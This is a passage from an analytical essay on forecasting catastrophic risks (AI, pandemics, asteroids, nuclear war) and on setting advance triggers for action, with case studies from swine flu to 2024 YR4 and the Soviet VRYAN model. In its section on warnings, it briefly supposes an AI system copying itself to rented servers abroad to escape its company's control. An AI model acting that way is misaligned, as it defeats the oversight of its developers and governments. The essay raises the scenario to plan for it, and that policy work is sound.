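This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here in nats, the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. Odds of 20 to 1 require $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, so reaching them takes on average about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.00724} \approx 410$$

independent question-years, where one question-year is one question about one year. If no epidemic occurs, 248 years are enough, but a single epidemic cancels the evidence from about 133 quiet years. If the true risk were 1.5% instead, showing that 0.3% was too low would take about 245 question-years.

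Asking more forecasters doesn't speed this up, because a hundred models that answer the same question for the same year are still tested against only one outcome. Splitting the question into 50 countries doesn't help either, since each country has about a fiftieth of the risk and so provides about a fiftieth of the evidence. Rarer events take longer still. Distinguishing a true risk of 0.01% a year from a forecast of 0.05% takes about 12,500 question-years. The 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 would favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by less than 3 to 1. These calculations also assume that the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, but a good warning may prevent the event and so appear wrong.

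A forecaster can instead show that their small probabilities are reliable on ordinary subjects. If they give 10,000 unrelated events a 0.3% chance each, about 30 should happen, and 150 would show that the forecasts were too low. This test requires very accurate records of what happened. Paleka and colleagues mention an error rate of 1–5% when AI search tools decide how questions resolved. Random errors at a rate of 1% would turn those 30 events into about 130, making a perfect forecaster's probabilities look four times too low. People therefore need to check every reported "yes" on low-probability questions. Even then, a good result is relevant to forecasts of catastrophe only if skill on ordinary subjects carries over.

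### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers some evidence on whether that skill carries over. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they explained their forecasts in writing and revised them in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

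The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to Hadshar, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction from AI, defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, with a 4% chance by 2100. Their medians for all causes together were 9.05% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction.

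The teams disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive this century and whether it could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that many people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that AI could use many different weapons and might need to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

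By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists their subjects, including bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. In September 2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

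Comparing the groups shows no link between accuracy and estimates of risk. The experts were much more worried about AI but did equally well at short-term forecasting, so the scores give no reason to prefer their 12% to the other group's 2.13%, or the reverse. Group averages can't show whether the more accurate people within each group were more or less worried than their colleagues. Also, skill at answering questions about solar power and carbon capture may have little to do with skill at judging extinction risk.

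### Superforecasters as the standard for AI

The case for treating superforecasters as the standard is weakest on AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

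Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median answer was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. He had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous problem by the end of 2027.

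Todd's examples show the same large error several times. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have been wrong about revenue, mathematics and programming together. Forecasters also got some things right, such as predicting that AI would not yet have large effects on employment and economic output.

Todd's findings don't necessarily conflict with the PNAS study, which found technology forecasts too high. A general technology category can include many questions about whether a company will launch a product on time, where delays are common, and these are very different from questions about the pace of AI research. An evaluator should check a predictor's bias on each narrow subject instead of applying one correction to all technology questions.

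Superforecasters who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because their own answers link the two. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070, respondents put the chance of extinction at 1%. Someone who now expects such systems much sooner than superforecasters did in 2022 should not keep using 0.225%. An AI system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench may also have learned to expect progress that is too slow, in which case its agreement with them would not be a reason to trust the forecast.

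### Consistency checks

Evaluators can test some forecasts immediately by looking for contradictions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models sets of logically related questions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, for instance. Another check uses the rule

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

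Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that AI will match expert virologists, a 1.5% chance of an epidemic if it does, and a 1% chance that both will happen. The first two numbers imply a 0.3% chance of both, so at least one of the three must be wrong. Evaluators can find this error without waiting to see whether an epidemic happens.

The researchers measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model, then compared this with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. The check on conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were much lower, at 0.60 and −0.36. These figures come from a small number of models from 2024, and part of the relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent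 and more accurate.

The researchers built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. It reduced the kinds of contradiction it targeted, but it did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is useless but still passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Developers should therefore keep some checks hidden and not train on them, or the results will soon stop being informative.

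The standard for passing is also too lenient for catastrophes. For a forecast $f$ of an event and $g$ of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)g}\right),$$

and the researchers counted a result below 0.01 as a pass. This tolerates 50% for an event and just under 60% for its opposite, which is reasonable for an election. But a model that gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance and its absence a 98.5% chance has $V \approx 0.005$ and passes easily, although its second answer implies a risk of 1.5%. A test for catastrophes should compare the ratio of the two risks, which is five here.

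Consistency checks can reveal errors in a set of forecasts, but passing them doesn't prove the forecasts are accurate. Two models can put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 10% and both be internally consistent. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

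### Reciprocal scoring

The organizers of the 2022 tournament could not reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and experts, and those whose predictions were closest got the highest scores. The idea is that someone who understands the arguments well should also know what other thoughtful people will conclude. There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also tend to be more accurate on short-term questions.

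Hadshar reports that people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares the medians for AI by 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score | 3% | 0.24% |

The difference among experts is striking but is based on five people. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may come from familiarity with each other. A person who is right when everyone else is wrong can lose under this method, so it is a poor way to find the first forecaster to notice a new danger.

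Reciprocal scoring is even less suitable for AI models. Language models' training data includes many surveys of expert opinion, and Kauk's 241 models gave very similar answers to a question that divided human researchers. A model could score well by repeating what experts usually say, without understanding the risk.

### Proxy questions

Forecasters who disagree about extinction can look for nearer events on which they also disagree. In a later project that Hadshar described, 22 people did this by searching for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. A concerned group among them put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

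Proxy questions can provide evidence far more quickly. If one side gives a series of precursors a 20% chance each and the other gives them 60%, and 20% is correct, about nine independent questions are enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first side. The epidemic forecasts above needed 410. But the result shows only who is better at forecasting precursors. The forecasters still have to judge how likely each precursor is to lead to a catastrophe, and outcomes before 2030 can't test that judgment.

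The two groups are also far apart. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Few single events before 2030 would provide evidence that strong, so evaluators should expect proxy questions to narrow the disagreement slowly. It helps to write down in advance how much each answer should change the estimate, because people may otherwise explain away an inconvenient result.

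### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The chance that an analysis is flawed can be far greater than the tiny risk it estimates, as in the earlier one-in-a-billion example. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), applied this point to arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. An analysis can fail because its theory is false, its model leaves out something important or its calculation contains an error.

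AI predictors can fail in the same ways. At launch, AIRO forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months. Suppose there is a 2% chance that such a forecast rests on a serious flaw, such as a search tool that can't find reports of the most relevant incidents, and that the risk in those cases is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds $0.02 \times 1\% = 0.02\%$, which brings the total to about 0.03%, three times the published figure. These inputs are invented, but a team could estimate the chance of a flaw by checking the system's most confident answers to ordinary questions. If events it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance happen five times in a thousand, its 0.01% forecast for a catastrophe deserves little trust.

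Such errors matter more for tiny estimates than for large ones. A forecast of 10% could be several percentage points too high or too low, but a forecast of 0.01% can be at most 0.01 percentage points too high and could be too low by almost any amount. Allowing for mistakes therefore nearly always raises a very small estimate.

The possibility that an analysis is wrong does not justify preparing for every claim that the world will end tomorrow, even though any such claim might rest on something science has missed. The risk if the analysis is wrong should be set at what a reasonable person would have believed without it. That risk is still extremely low for a bizarre threat, but it is much higher for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control, so a flaw in the forecast would matter far more in those cases. A second team that builds its own predictor from different data can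 reduce the chance of a shared mistake, which will usually improve the estimate more than another decimal place from the first system.

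## Deciding in advance when to act and who acts

If officials wait for a warning before discussing how to respond, they usually have little time and incomplete evidence. They can decide much of the response in advance by working out how high a probability would justify each action, and by giving a named institution the money and authority to carry it out.

### When a forecast justifies an action

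Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster, $L$ the loss if it happens, $r$ the share of that loss that an action would prevent and $C$ the action's cost. Without the action, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, society pays $C$ and still expects to lose $(1-r)pL$. Acting is therefore better when

$$C + (1-r)pL < pL, \quad \text{or} \quad prL > C.$$

AIRO's launch forecast gave a 0.04% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity within 12 months. Ten percent of the world's population is about 825 million people, so the expected loss is at least $0.0004 \times 825$ million, or about 330,000 deaths. An action that cut this risk by a hundredth, from 0.04% to 0.0396%, would save about 3,300 lives on average. That average comes from a tiny chance of saving hundreds of millions of people. In any given year, the action would almost certainly save nobody, because the catastrophe probably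 wouldn't happen anyway.

At AIRO's rate of $2.2 million per death, the action would be worth up to about $7 billion a year.

The rule also shows where to set a trigger. An action is worth taking once the probability exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}.$$

If a pandemic would kill 825 million people and $1 billion of spare vaccine factories would prevent 5% of the deaths, the factories are worth building when the annual probability of the pandemic is above about 0.001%. If closing the world's borders would cost $5 trillion and prevent 30% of the deaths, it is worth doing only when the probability is above about 0.9%. These inputs are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is realistic. A government that waits for a single high threshold before doing anything will miss the cheap actions that made sense much earlier.

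Planners can often decide without a precise probability. If the forecast annual risk of such a pandemic were 0.01%, the factories would still be worth building if the true risk were a ninth of that, and closing the borders would make sense only if it were about 90 times higher. Planners need a more accurate forecast only when the range of plausible probabilities includes the trigger. They are often more uncertain about $r$ than about the probability, because nobody has tested most of these actions on a disaster of this size. The cost $C$ should also include any harm the action does, and some actions, such as a military strike, could themselves cause a catastrophe.

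The rule works badly for tiny chances of huge losses. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ future human lives. If they all count, removing 1% of a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and would outrank most health programmes. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, and the action might increase the danger by just as much in some way nobody has considered. A planner should want some evidence for the probability, such as a known mechanism or a comparable past event, before multiplying it by a number this large.

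If an agency compares many threats and acts on the most alarming estimate, that estimate is probably too high. Suppose 20 threats are equally dangerous and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will then typically be about eight times too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The usual correction is to move an extreme estimate towards the average for similar threats. If half of the variation between estimates comes from error, the estimate should move halfway on a logarithmic scale, so a 1% estimate in a group that averages 0.01% would become 0.1%. When there is time, it is better to check the evidence behind the high estimate.

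### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected hundreds of recruits, but investigators found no sign that it was spreading anywhere else.

Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the US government's response in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). On 10 March, an expert committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity, and manufacturers had to order eggs quickly to grow a vaccine before winter. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't argue about those numbers at the meeting.

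The CDC's director, David Sencer, then described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in a memo to his superiors and called the situation "go or no go". He recommended vaccinating the whole population of 213 million within three months. President Gerald Ford announced the programme the same month, and Congress provided $135 million.

Vaccination started on 1 October, and 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, in vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases from October to January, 532 of them in people who had recently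 had the vaccine. It estimated the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases.

The pandemic never came, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Concern about Guillain-Barré syndrome has been a major reason for lower acceptance of flu vaccines since the programme, according to NEJM Clinician. A false alarm can therefore make the public less willing to cooperate when the next threat is real.

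Sencer and Millar, who helped to run the programme, still defended it 30 years later. In earlier pandemics, manufacturers had never had time to make much vaccine before the virus spread. This time they did, and the officials feared that if they waited for more outbreaks, the disease would spread faster than people could be vaccinated. The programme's direct cost was less than $500 million in 2005 money, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake.

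Richard Krause, who had just become head of the government's infectious disease institute in 1976, also supported the vaccination. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006), he calls the episode a false alarm but also a useful "fire drill". A few years later, critics accused him of responding too slowly to AIDS. An agency that acts early enough will probably raise some false alarms.

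### Two decisions with different deadlines

The absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the officials were wrong to prepare for one. Neustadt and Fineberg's more serious criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions. Manufacturers needed an order in March, but the decision on whether to vaccinate healthy people could wait until the vaccine was ready.

To compare vaccinating at once with storing the vaccine until a second outbreak, let $r_0$ be the share of deaths prevented by vaccinating at once and $r_1$ the smaller share prevented by waiting. If a second outbreak reliably shows that the threat is real, waiting is better when

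$$(1-p)C > p(r_0-r_1)L.$$

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids if the alarm is false. The right side is the expected loss from starting late. Suppose a pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans, and that vaccination would prevent 40% of those deaths if it started early and 20% if it started late. With a 5% chance of a pandemic, waiting leads to $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 50{,}000 = 500$ more expected deaths. That is worse than about 400 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which most patients survive.

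But by October, health officials had watched for swine flu through the southern hemisphere's winter and had received only scattered reports of cases in farmers in the American Midwest. If this evidence reduced the chance of a pandemic to 0.1%, waiting would add only ten expected deaths, and under the same rule officials would keep the vaccine in storage. Nobody knew about the side effect yet, but officials planning to inject 200 million people could have allowed for an unknown one.

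The case for waiting depends on how quickly health workers could have vaccinated people after a second outbreak. Sencer's staff rejected storing the vaccine because it took two weeks to produce immunity, while flu developed within days of infection and could spread by air travel. Some sceptical state officials later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months. If two months was too slow, $r_1$ would be close to zero and the argument for early vaccination would be much stronger.

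In the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend a trigger that everybody can understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. They also want officials to say what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead, a question that one committee member, Russell Alexander, had raised in 1976. President Ford had announced no such conditions, so he had no clear reason to reconsider as long as his advisers told him a pandemic was still possible.

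### Asteroid thresholds and 2024 YR4

Space agencies agreed on thresholds for action against asteroids years before they had an asteroid to apply them to. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks dangerous objects and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which brings together space agencies, considers how to deflect these objects. The thresholds in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* date from 2017.

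| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Countries start to prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts to plan space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Planning for a space mission starts at a lower probability than planning for ground preparations because a mission takes much longer to prepare. Ground preparations are also more useful once astronomers know roughly where the object would land. SMPAG describes the 1% warning threshold as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late.

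In December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth in 2032. On 29 January 2025, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and warned that an impact could cause severe blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a warning, according to the Global Challenges Foundation, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs notified every member state.

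IAWN also told governments that more observations could raise the chance of impact to "a couple tens of percent", but would more likely bring it back below 1%. A few days later, at its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), the network agreed to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10% and an all-clear if it fell below 1%. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had dropped to 0.004% by 23 February. IAWN issued the all-clear, its *Final Notification* (2025), the next day. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that a remaining chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon fell to zero in March 2026.

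The estimated chance of an impact normally rises before it falls when an asteroid is going to miss. Astronomers can predict the asteroid's future position only as a long, narrow region, and the chance of an impact is roughly the share of that region that the Earth covers. If new observations halve the region and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles. Once the Earth falls outside the region, the chance drops to almost nothing. People who don't know this may mistake a rise from 1.3% to 3.1% for a trend towards disaster.

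Consistency also limits how often a forecast should rise to a given level. If a consistent forecast starts at $p_0$, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level $b$ is at most $p_0/b$. The chance of rising from 1.3% to 10% was therefore at most 13%. Planners can use this limit to estimate how often they will need each stage of a response. If a predictor's 1% warnings reach 10% half the time, it is updating inconsistently or its early forecasts are too low.

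About 99 in 100 warnings issued at a 1% chance of impact should turn out to be false alarms. This is acceptable because a warning mostly takes up telescope and staff time. SMPAG lists three earlier asteroids, including Apophis, that briefly seemed to threaten the Earth before better observations ruled out an impact.

The thresholds still left room for argument, because mission planning required an asteroid larger than 50 metres and this one was probably between 40 and 90 metres across. A space telescope later measured it at about 60 metres, but IAWN had already issued the all-clear. A trigger should specify what happens when a measurement is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been met.

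### Flood money in Bangladesh and the pandemic bonds

In July 2020, the UN's emergency fund released about $5 million for floods in Bangladesh before the water peaked. Aid agencies had agreed on the plan in advance. A longer-range forecast put them on standby, and a national forecast about five days ahead triggered the aid. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households.

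Economists later compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. The recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better. This was not a randomised trial, so other differences between the households may explain part of the gap. A false alarm would have done little harm, because poor families would simply have had an extra $53 to spend.

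The World Bank's pandemic bonds were much slower to pay out. After the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, the bank wanted a way to send money to poor countries early in an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. These included a minimum number of deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country and, for most diseases, a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

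The bonds paid nothing during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The epidemic killed more than 2,200 people, but too few of them died in a second country to meet the conditions for a payout. COVID-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The bank then divided about $196 million among 64 countries. If cases double every week, they multiply about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so a fixed 12-week wait largely defeats the purpose of early funding.

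The trigger was slow because investors wanted conditions that no government could manipulate, and confirmed deaths are easier to check than a forecast. But deaths come late in an outbreak, and poor countries with few tests may not be able to confirm them.

| Scheme | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | Officials' judgment | Side effects, money and public trust | 45 million vaccinated, no pandemic |
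| Asteroid warnings | Over 1% chance of impact | Telescope and staff time | All-clear within four weeks |
| Flood money in Bangladesh | Flood forecasts | Cash that families can still use | Cash arrived before the flood peaked |
| Pandemic bonds | Deaths, spread and a 12-week wait | Investors' money | Payment came after worldwide spread |

The asteroid and flood schemes worked well because they responded to forecasts, started with cheap actions and left little to negotiate after the warning. The bonds had money and clear rules, but too much harm had to occur before they paid out. The vaccination programme started early enough, but its first step was nearly its most expensive, and it had no agreed condition for stopping.

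They also had forecasts that could be checked, an advantage that will be hard to copy. Three centres calculated the asteroid's chance of impact from the laws of motion and agreed, and flood forecasters can test their models against many past floods. AIRO's four models gave widely different estimates of the risk from AI, and replacing one of them could move the median across a threshold. For AI and engineered pandemics, a forecast from a single system should probably trigger only cheap steps, such as a search for more evidence. More expensive steps should also require a similar forecast from an independently built system or an observed precursor, such as a confirmed outbreak.

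### AI companies' forecasts about their own models

AI companies have their own triggers, usually called if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified dangerous capability in tests, the developer must apply safeguards it chose earlier. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. It adds that the thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

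Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The company can meet this threshold based on expectations alone. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

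A trigger based on expectations makes sense when safeguards take a long time to build. If better security takes six months to install and a dangerous model will be ready in four, a company that waits for test results will act too late. But outsiders would struggle to check an expectation, and a company under commercial pressure could persuade itself that progress will be slow. A dated forecast would be easier to judge. For example, a company could give a 70% chance that its research will move three times as fast within a year, and name an outside evaluator to measure the speed.

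Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay will last at least six weeks and applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he would like to see in law.

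The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the training run with better methods.

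Waiting before using a new model for research would do more. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model to improve AI capabilities for 14 days after training it. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives the median delay if developers kept to each rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
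|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a model of how AI would speed up its own development. They are still useful for comparing policies, since a waiting period applies to every new model while a single training delay happens once. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of models came before AI became extremely dangerous, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days, and researchers could keep using older models throughout.

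The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and that waiting that long would require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a delay of weeks would be far too short.

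Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies needed predictable pacing that others could verify rather than one-off decisions, and that they should use the time to add serious controls. A better trigger would therefore specify what work must be finished during a delay and who checks it, so that training resumes when the safeguards are ready rather than after six weeks regardless.

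### Who receives a warning and who must answer it

Researchers have paid far more attention to producing warnings than to responding to them. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 324 papers on AI and natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes. Of these, 55% dealt with understanding the risk, 38% with monitoring and forecasting, 6% with communicating warnings and 1% with preparing a response. These counts don't measure how well countries respond, but Tiggeloven and colleagues also note that every continent has places without working plans for acting on a warning.

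When an asteroid poses a threat, IAWN notifies two designated bodies: the UN office, which informs governments, and SMPAG, which can start to plan a mission. The arrangements for AI are less complete. The EU's AI Act and a California law already require developers to report serious incidents, and a similar New York law applies from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws rest on the assumption that the authority receiving a report can find the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. The laws don't specify how a government should do any of this.

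If an AI system copies itself from a company's computers to rented servers abroad, the company may notice first, but it can't order a foreign cloud provider to shut the servers down. A cybersecurity agency may know how to trace the system but lack the legal power to stop it. If each assumes the other is in charge, neither will act, even on an accurate warning.

A warning about an AI company should go to at least two recipients, including one outside the company, so that nobody with a financial interest in silence can suppress it. One institution should then have to reply by a fixed deadline, either by acting, by explaining in writing why it will not, or by stating what further evidence it is waiting for. Officials could still decide not to act on a prediction, but they could no longer ignore a warning without leaving a record. This requirement also suits warnings from organisations such as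 Sentinel, which had almost no money to respond itself.

Whoever has to answer needs independent advice. Neustadt and Fineberg found that flu experts who had worked together for years tended to agree too readily and to oversell their conclusions. They recommend asking outside scientists to check the reasoning, and people who run clinics and state programmes to look for practical problems. One senior health official told them that spending one day listing everything that could go wrong would have caught many of the problems of 1976.

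### Preparing for threats that nobody foresaw

Plans for one specific threat can fail even when officials choose roughly the right threat. Pandemic flu was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The UK's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an estimated annual chance below one in 100,000. A new threat can easily fall outside both limits until it is too late to prepare.

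Mengesha and colleagues propose to plan around what a government must be able to do, whichever threat arrives:

1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The team used four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, it varied three features, such as whether somebody intends the harm.
2. List the actions a government might need to take, such as cutting off a dangerous system's access to computing power.
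3. Rate each action in each scenario. Raters ask whether it would help, whether a government could do it in time without special preparation, whether anything could replace it and what harm it might cause.
4. Choose the actions to prepare, for example those that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm.

Variety in the first step matters because the scenarios determine what a government prepares for. When US officials used 15 scenarios to plan for national emergencies, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

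In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most methods of choosing between actions. Governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 rated actions in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of them all working would be only $0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$. A government with most of the necessary powers could therefore still fail.

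These results are only a demonstration. The team rated 13 of the 65 actions on its list, each at most twice, using its own judgment. The method also doesn't determine when a government should start to pay for an expensive capability. Deciding that still requires a decision rule and some estimate of the risk.

The decision rule shows why general preparations can be worth more than they first appear. If threat $i$ has probability $p_i$ and loss $L_i$, and a capability prevents a share $r_i$ of that loss, its expected benefit is approximately

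$$\sum_i p_i r_i L_i.$$

Suppose ten threats would each cause the same loss and each have a 0.1% chance of happening. A capability that prevents 2% of the loss from each is worth as much as a specialised defence that prevents 20% of the loss from one. The general capability may also help against a threat missing from the list, whereas the specialised defence probably won't.

Some of this preparation takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments begin by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, these response networks formed only after the crisis had begun. A short unannounced drill would show whether the people expected to act know that they are responsible and whether they have the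 legal power to do so.

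## When a warning invites a first strike: the Soviet VRYAN program

A government that launches a nuclear first strike on a false warning starts the war it was trying to avoid, whereas vaccinating people too early can do harm but doesn't start a pandemic. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union ran a huge search for signs that the United States was about to attack, along with a computer model intended to show when the danger had become too great.

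Soviet intelligence called the search RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Adding a V for "surprise" gives VRYAN. Many writers use both names for the whole effort, but here RYAN means the search by human agents and VRYAN means the model.

### A single score for the balance of power

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest public account of the model. The US government declassified it in 2015 but blacked out many of the passages that identify its sources, so outsiders can't check all its claims about the model.

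The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s and started using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The software combined these data into a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

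| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

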